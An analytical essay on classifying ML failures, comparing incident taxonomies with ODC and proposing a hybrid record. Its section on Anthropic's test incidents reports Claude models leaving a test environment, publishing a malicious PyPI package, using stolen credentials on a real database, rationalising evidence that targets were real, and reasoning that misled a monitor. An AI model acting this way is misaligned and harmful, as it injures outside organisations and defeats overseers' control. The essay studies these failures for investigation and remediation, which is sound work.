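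In the first 41 incidents, annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, and they marked 51 percent of all their labels as "potential". IEEE's failure record has room for only one fault, so it would have lost most of this information. The average may be too high, since annotators did not have to show that removing each cause would have prevented the failure.

When reports lack technical detail, Pittaras and McGregor have annotators consult the methods and causes recorded for earlier incidents with the same goal. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it makes the records less independent. If annotators have blamed a limited dataset for ten failures of face recognition, they are more likely to blame one for the eleventh, and the growing count then looks like evidence that limited datasets cause these failures.

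Some of the labels also describe failures rather than causes. AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "generalization failure" as the most common known technical failure, with 68 incidents, and "limited dataset" as the most common potential one, with 26. A news report can show that a car's software failed in an unfamiliar situation, but establishing a generalization failure in the stricter sense requires checking the code, data and objective, which outsiders can rarely do. "Misinformation generation hazard", listed as a known failure in 36 incidents, also describes what might go wrong without giving the reason.

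Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that 188 of more than 750 incidents had GMF labels. They consider some uncertainty about causes unavoidable, because the relevant logs may no longer exist and because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. They also note that the taxonomy doesn't suit incidents in which somebody misused a working system, such as political deepfakes.

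*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and attributed most of them to how people used the systems. That supports including "use" as a possible location of a cause, but the proportion may differ inside a company. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which sorted 202 incidents into 13 types across four stages of a system's life, notes that problems in internal processes were absent or under-represented because organisations disclose little about them.

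*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written at Microsoft and Harvard, classifies failures from a security team's point of view. It lists 11 intentional failure modes, in which someone attacks the system, and 6 unintended ones. In 7 of the 11 attacks, the attacker needs no unauthorised access in the traditional sense. For example, someone who copies a model by sending it well-chosen questions may be using the service as any customer could. Kumar and colleagues tried the list with 23 outside partners, and Microsoft then added a threat model for machine learning to its development process.

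The list is less suitable for diagnosis. Its unintended modes include reward hacking, which involves a flawed objective, and common corruptions such as tilted or noisy images, which are triggers. They also include incomplete testing, which may explain why nobody noticed a problem but not why the model had it. Ordinary code appears only among the attacks, as a weakness that someone exploits, so a tensor shape that a programmer got wrong by accident has no obvious place. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggests treating the intentional modes as candidates for the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of the kinds of weakness behind security holes. That would suit them well, since a CWE entry doesn't have to explain a particular failure.

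Safety engineers usually analyze failures before they happen. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each step of a process could fail, rates each for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the ratings to set priorities. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply this method to an eleven-step pipeline. The first five steps concern data, from request to preprocessing. One possible failure is a data request that arrives so late that the season changes before anyone collects the images.

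These steps divide "data" more finely than the other schemes do, which would help a company locate its data problems. But the objective has no step of its own, so a flawed reward would have to go under training or tuning. Multiplying the ratings also hides differences that a failure record should keep. On scales from 1 to 10, a rare fatal failure might get 10 × 2 × 3 and a frequent nuisance 2 × 10 × 3, and both come to 60.

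Schmitt and colleagues also describe ISO 21448, a road vehicle safety standard that requires developers to look for "functional insufficiencies", including in the specification of machine learning. The term is useful because a part can be insufficient while working exactly as designed. The help desk's pipeline, which produces a good model with one seed and a bad one with another, is better described as insufficient than as faulty. A hybrid record could let the engineer mark a cause as either a fault or an insufficiency.

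The most recent of these schemes, by Pan and colleagues, has four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its results, the agent's conduct, and networks and governance. They place the cybersecurity test incidents of 2026 on all four. An agent found a way out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary, affected real systems without permission and exposed weak oversight. The levels are a helpful checklist for investigators, but if every serious incident belongs to all of them, counting incidents by level does little to distinguish one from another. The first level also combines software failures with wrong predictions, which a hybrid scheme most needs to separate.

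| Scheme | What one entry describes | Most useful addition | Main gap for a hybrid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF (Pittaras and McGregor) | A public incident | Several causes, each known or potential, with the supporting text | Some labels for causes describe failures; no field for remedies |
| Kumar and colleagues | A way to attack a system or for it to fail | Attacks that need no unauthorised access | No class for accidental coding mistakes |
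| ML FMEA (Schmitt and colleagues) | A possible failure of a pipeline step | Five separate steps for data | No separate step for the objective |
| Pan and colleagues | A failure at one or more levels | Evidence tied to a version and conditions of use | Code faults and wrong predictions share a level |

### How well people agree on ordinary defects

A hybrid scheme should not be required to produce more agreement than the classic schemes achieve on ordinary code. Falessi and Cantone (2008), in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, gave 112 second-year students six hours of training in ODC, then three hours to classify the single defect planted in each of 24 pieces of code. Falessi and Cantone concluded that people need training before they agree with one another and classify effectively, and that some of ODC's categories are close together. The students averaged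 five minutes per defect, above the four-minute limit that Chillarege gives for programmers classifying their own fixes.

Experienced engineers have trouble too. *Monitoring and Improving the Quality of ODC Data*, by Saraiya, Lohner and Baik, reports that engineers at Motorola often found the classification ambiguous and questioned whether its attributes were independent. By the time managers doubted the data for a release, its developers had moved on to the next release and had no reason to correct old records.

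Motorola used a table of how often each defect type had occurred with each trigger to warn engineers when they entered a rare combination, so that they could reconsider. Of the timing defects, for example, 44 percent had surfaced through concurrency and none through backward compatibility. Some of the percentages may be based on very few defects. The documentation defects are split 67 to 33 between two triggers, which could come from just three defects. Engineers might also change correct but unusual entries to avoid the warning, which would make the table look more accurate than it is. Saraiya and colleagues explicitly advise against changing entries for this reason.

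Islam and colleagues' raters also needed training before they agreed. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators using a taxonomy of AI harms but did not eliminate it, partly because people bring different experiences to the task. A hybrid scheme should therefore come with training and worked examples. To compare it fairly with ODC, the same people should apply both schemes after the same amount of training in each.

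### Anthropic's test incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In each case the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's machines. The model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside partner, had left the network open.

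In the most serious case for a classifier, Claude Mythos 5 read that employees of the fictional company would install a Python package that did not yet exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them, at a security company, leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

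Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test.) Anthropic's explanation was that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they reached was simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation because it had relied too much on Claude's statements about what it believed. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to cause harm to complete a task. It had also discovered a fourth incident, from January.

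Experiments on the Mythos 5 run prompted much of this revision. When researchers showed the model each result from the run in isolation, it judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems, but during the run it had clearly said so in only about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the attack. Stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 percent, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of replays with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, and in 22 percent of those replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

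A hybrid scheme needs an entry for the model's conduct, separate from the one for the network misconfiguration. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* locates the problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because one partner had built all four tests. The models could not have reached outside systems if that partner had isolated the network. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Fixing the misconfiguration would not have prevented that failure, so the model's conduct meets the test for a separate cause.

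A hybrid record of the PyPI incident might begin as follows. Its fields combine those in existing schemes and are not part of any standard.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Mythos 5 published a malicious package and entered an outside company's database |
| Requirement missed | No access to real systems without permission; the prompt did not state this |
| Version and conditions | Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off, in a partner's test environment |
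| Trigger | No single one established; the model found working internet access and a package name nobody had registered |
| Actual harm | 15 systems ran the package; one company lost credentials and had its database entered |
| Potential harm | Theft of credentials from anyone who installed the package during the hour or less it was available |
| Related failures | Three other incidents with the same open network |
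| Revisions | 30 July: mainly operational. September: operational and misaligned conduct |

The causes go in separate entries. The confidence figures are illustrative judgments based on Anthropic's evidence.

| Cause | Part of the system | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test network was open to the internet | Operating environment | Anthropic confirmed the open path | 0.95 |
| The prompt did not say which systems were off limits | Requirements | In replays, a reminder of the scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last | 0.8 |
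| The model explained away evidence and pressed on | Learned behaviour; origin in the pipeline unknown | 79% of results judged real in isolation, about 1% during the run | 0.85 |
| Training included too few tasks that reward stopping | Training tasks and their rewards | A version trained with more of them scored better for biased reasoning | 0.6 |

The last two causes are linked, because the shortage of training tasks would explain the conduct. Recording them separately lets the engineer be fairly sure that the model behaved recklessly but unsure why. Anthropic looked for a root cause in training and did not find a definitive one. Anthropic and its partner also failed to monitor the tests closely enough to notice the problem. This failure belongs in a separate entry about detection, because better monitoring might have stopped the attack without changing the model's tendency to attempt it.

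Under ODC, the open network would be an "assignment" defect if the repair changed one setting, and the prompt could count as an interface defect. Neither type describes the model's conduct, which worried Anthropic most, so an ODC database would contain two routine defects and no record of that conduct.

The list of remedies shows why the scheme needs a field for side effects. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with an early set of tasks that rewarded the model for stopping when it met a legitimate obstacle. There was weak evidence that such tasks made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now considers that choice a mistake and no longer believes the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness. The two versions also differed in a penalty for unnecessary questions, so comparing them could not isolate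 the effect of either change.

In a later, cleaner comparison, two models branched from the same checkpoint partway through training. One became the released Mythos 5, and the other received a wider range of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning was 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the other. This is good evidence for the remedy, but the scenarios were simulated and another model assigned the scores.

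Two other remedies had limits. A reminder of the test's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. One of Anthropic's offline monitors would have flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it would have flagged about 50 percent. Recording only "reminder added" or "monitor added" would give the next team far too much confidence in either remedy.

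The record also needs a denominator, as Pan and colleagues recommend for incident reports generally. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic simulated the situation, with an automated auditor trying to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Most of the 141,006 runs probably didn't combine an unsolvable task with an open network, so neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use.

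The four incidents need more than one record because the models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, since it had the same name as the fictional one. In replays, Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when given hints that nobody had authorised the attack. A clearer statement of authority might therefore prevent the Opus 4.7 failure but not the Mythos 5 one. Opus 4.7's four runs, however, all involved attacks on the same company in the same test. They fit what the AI Incident Database calls variants, which are incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same system, so one record with a count of four is enough.

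### Two shorter records

Most failures need far less. The two records below cover the help desk's accented-letter bug and ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.

| Field | Accented letters | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Accuracy on Polish messages ten points lower than in testing | "Goblin" 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers |
| Requirement missed | 95% of Polish messages sorted correctly | None in writing; OpenAI judged the habit unwanted |
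| Cause | Live program removes accents that the training code kept | Reward for the Nerdy personality favoured creature words |
| Part of the system | Surrounding code | Objective, and later training data |
| ODC type | Algorithm, incorrect | None |
| Evidence | Accuracy recovers when the accents return | Higher rewards for such answers in 76.2% of the datasets examined |
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.8 |
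| Remedy | Delete the line that strips accents | Remove the reward, filter the data, add an instruction |
| Side effects | None in a full retest | Users lost the Nerdy personality |

For the accent bug, the hybrid record adds little to ODC beyond the requirement and the retest. A programmer who deletes the line could fill in the record in a few minutes. The goblin record has no ODC type because the type would depend on the remedy. Its confidence is lower because there was no second training run that differed only in the reward. If OpenAI or anyone else did such a run, the entry could change, but the description of the failure would not.

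The same format would work for the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The entry would list several suspected rewards instead of one, each with a lower confidence.

### The case for two schemes

Many teams would be better off with separate schemes. ODC is useful because its records are short and its types stay the same, so a manager can compare hundreds of records. A team with 2,000 code defects and 15 failures of a learned model would gain little from adding remedies, confidence figures and causal chains to all 2,015 records. The work may also be split between programmers, who correct the code, and a separate group, often at another company, that trains the model.

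A shared vocabulary can also encourage false comparisons. Kumar and colleagues found that software developers and lawyers frequently matched machine learning failures to traditional attacks such as data theft, and wrote their document partly to explain the differences. Calling a missing training example "function, missing" encourages the same mistake and could prompt a pointless design review.

Someone has to choose a scheme before knowing the cause. Users who complained about Claude's answers in 2025 could not tell that servers and a compiler were at fault, and in July 2026 Anthropic itself at first attributed the break-ins mainly to operations. With two separate databases, an early misjudgment can send the record to people who cannot fix the problem. If both kinds of cause contributed, each database would contain only part of the explanation.

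These objections mostly apply to separate failure records, so the causes can still have separate vocabularies. A team could write one short record for each failure, then attach an ODC record for each cause in code and a fuller record, with evidence and confidence, for each cause elsewhere. Programmers would keep their familiar defect types and could still compare the distribution of those types with earlier projects. An organisation that uses no learned models would have no reason to change anything.

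### How to test it

Unlike AIODC's trial, a trial of a hybrid scheme should include failures that nobody has fixed. The sample might contain 200 cases, with 50 code bugs and 150 failures of data, objective or generalization, including some that the original investigators never explained. Some of the faults should be planted so that the right answer is known. Results for the planted faults should be reported separately, because methods for locating faults in agents' logs have done far better on planted errors than on natural ones.

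Raters who had no part in designing the scheme would classify the cases independently after a fixed amount of training. They would also apply ODC to the code bugs, which would show how much agreement to expect from these raters. Because a case can have several causes, the analyst should calculate kappa separately for each part of the system, based on whether each rater listed a cause there. Suppose two raters each list the objective as a cause in 10 of 100 cases, and 6 of those cases overlap. They agree on 92 of the 100 cases, but kappa is only 0.56.

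Coverage is the share of cases that raters can classify without resorting to "other". "Unknown" should be counted separately, because it is often the right entry for a learned model. Vague categories make high coverage easy to achieve, and a scheme that puts every case under "model behaviour" has perfect coverage but is useless. Coverage is therefore meaningful only alongside good agreement between raters.

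The most demanding test is whether the assigned cause predicts which remedy will work. For each case, the researchers would prepare several remedies in advance, such as more data, a changed objective, a code correction and a different setting. They would try each one over several training runs and measure its effect on the failure and how many correct answers became wrong. The raters must not see these results, because they could then infer the cause from the successful remedy, as raters using ODC do by design, and the prediction would be trivially right.

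The remedy matching the raters' diagnosis should be compared with a simple rule, such as always trying the remedy that works most often. Suppose the rule succeeds in 40 of 100 cases and the matching remedy succeeds in 60. The advantage is 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent range of about 6 to 34 if the samples are treated as independent. With only 25 cases, the same difference could easily arise by chance.

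Such a trial is practical only for small models. Testing four remedies on each of a hundred cases, with ten training runs per remedy, would require 4,000 runs. For large models, researchers could replay incidents from saved points, as Anthropic did, and test changes to prompts and permissions without retraining. For a few cases, they could also test some training causes by removing part of the training data and training again, which METR includes among the tools for a thorough investigation.

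The trial could also show that the hybrid scheme is not worth adopting. Raters might agree on ODC types for code but do little better than chance at naming the other parts of the system, in which case the fuller cause records would add work and unreliable data. Or raters might agree well, but their diagnoses might predict successful remedies no better than the simple rule does. In either case, a team would do better to keep ODC for code and, for learned models, to record only the failure and the measured results of each remedy.
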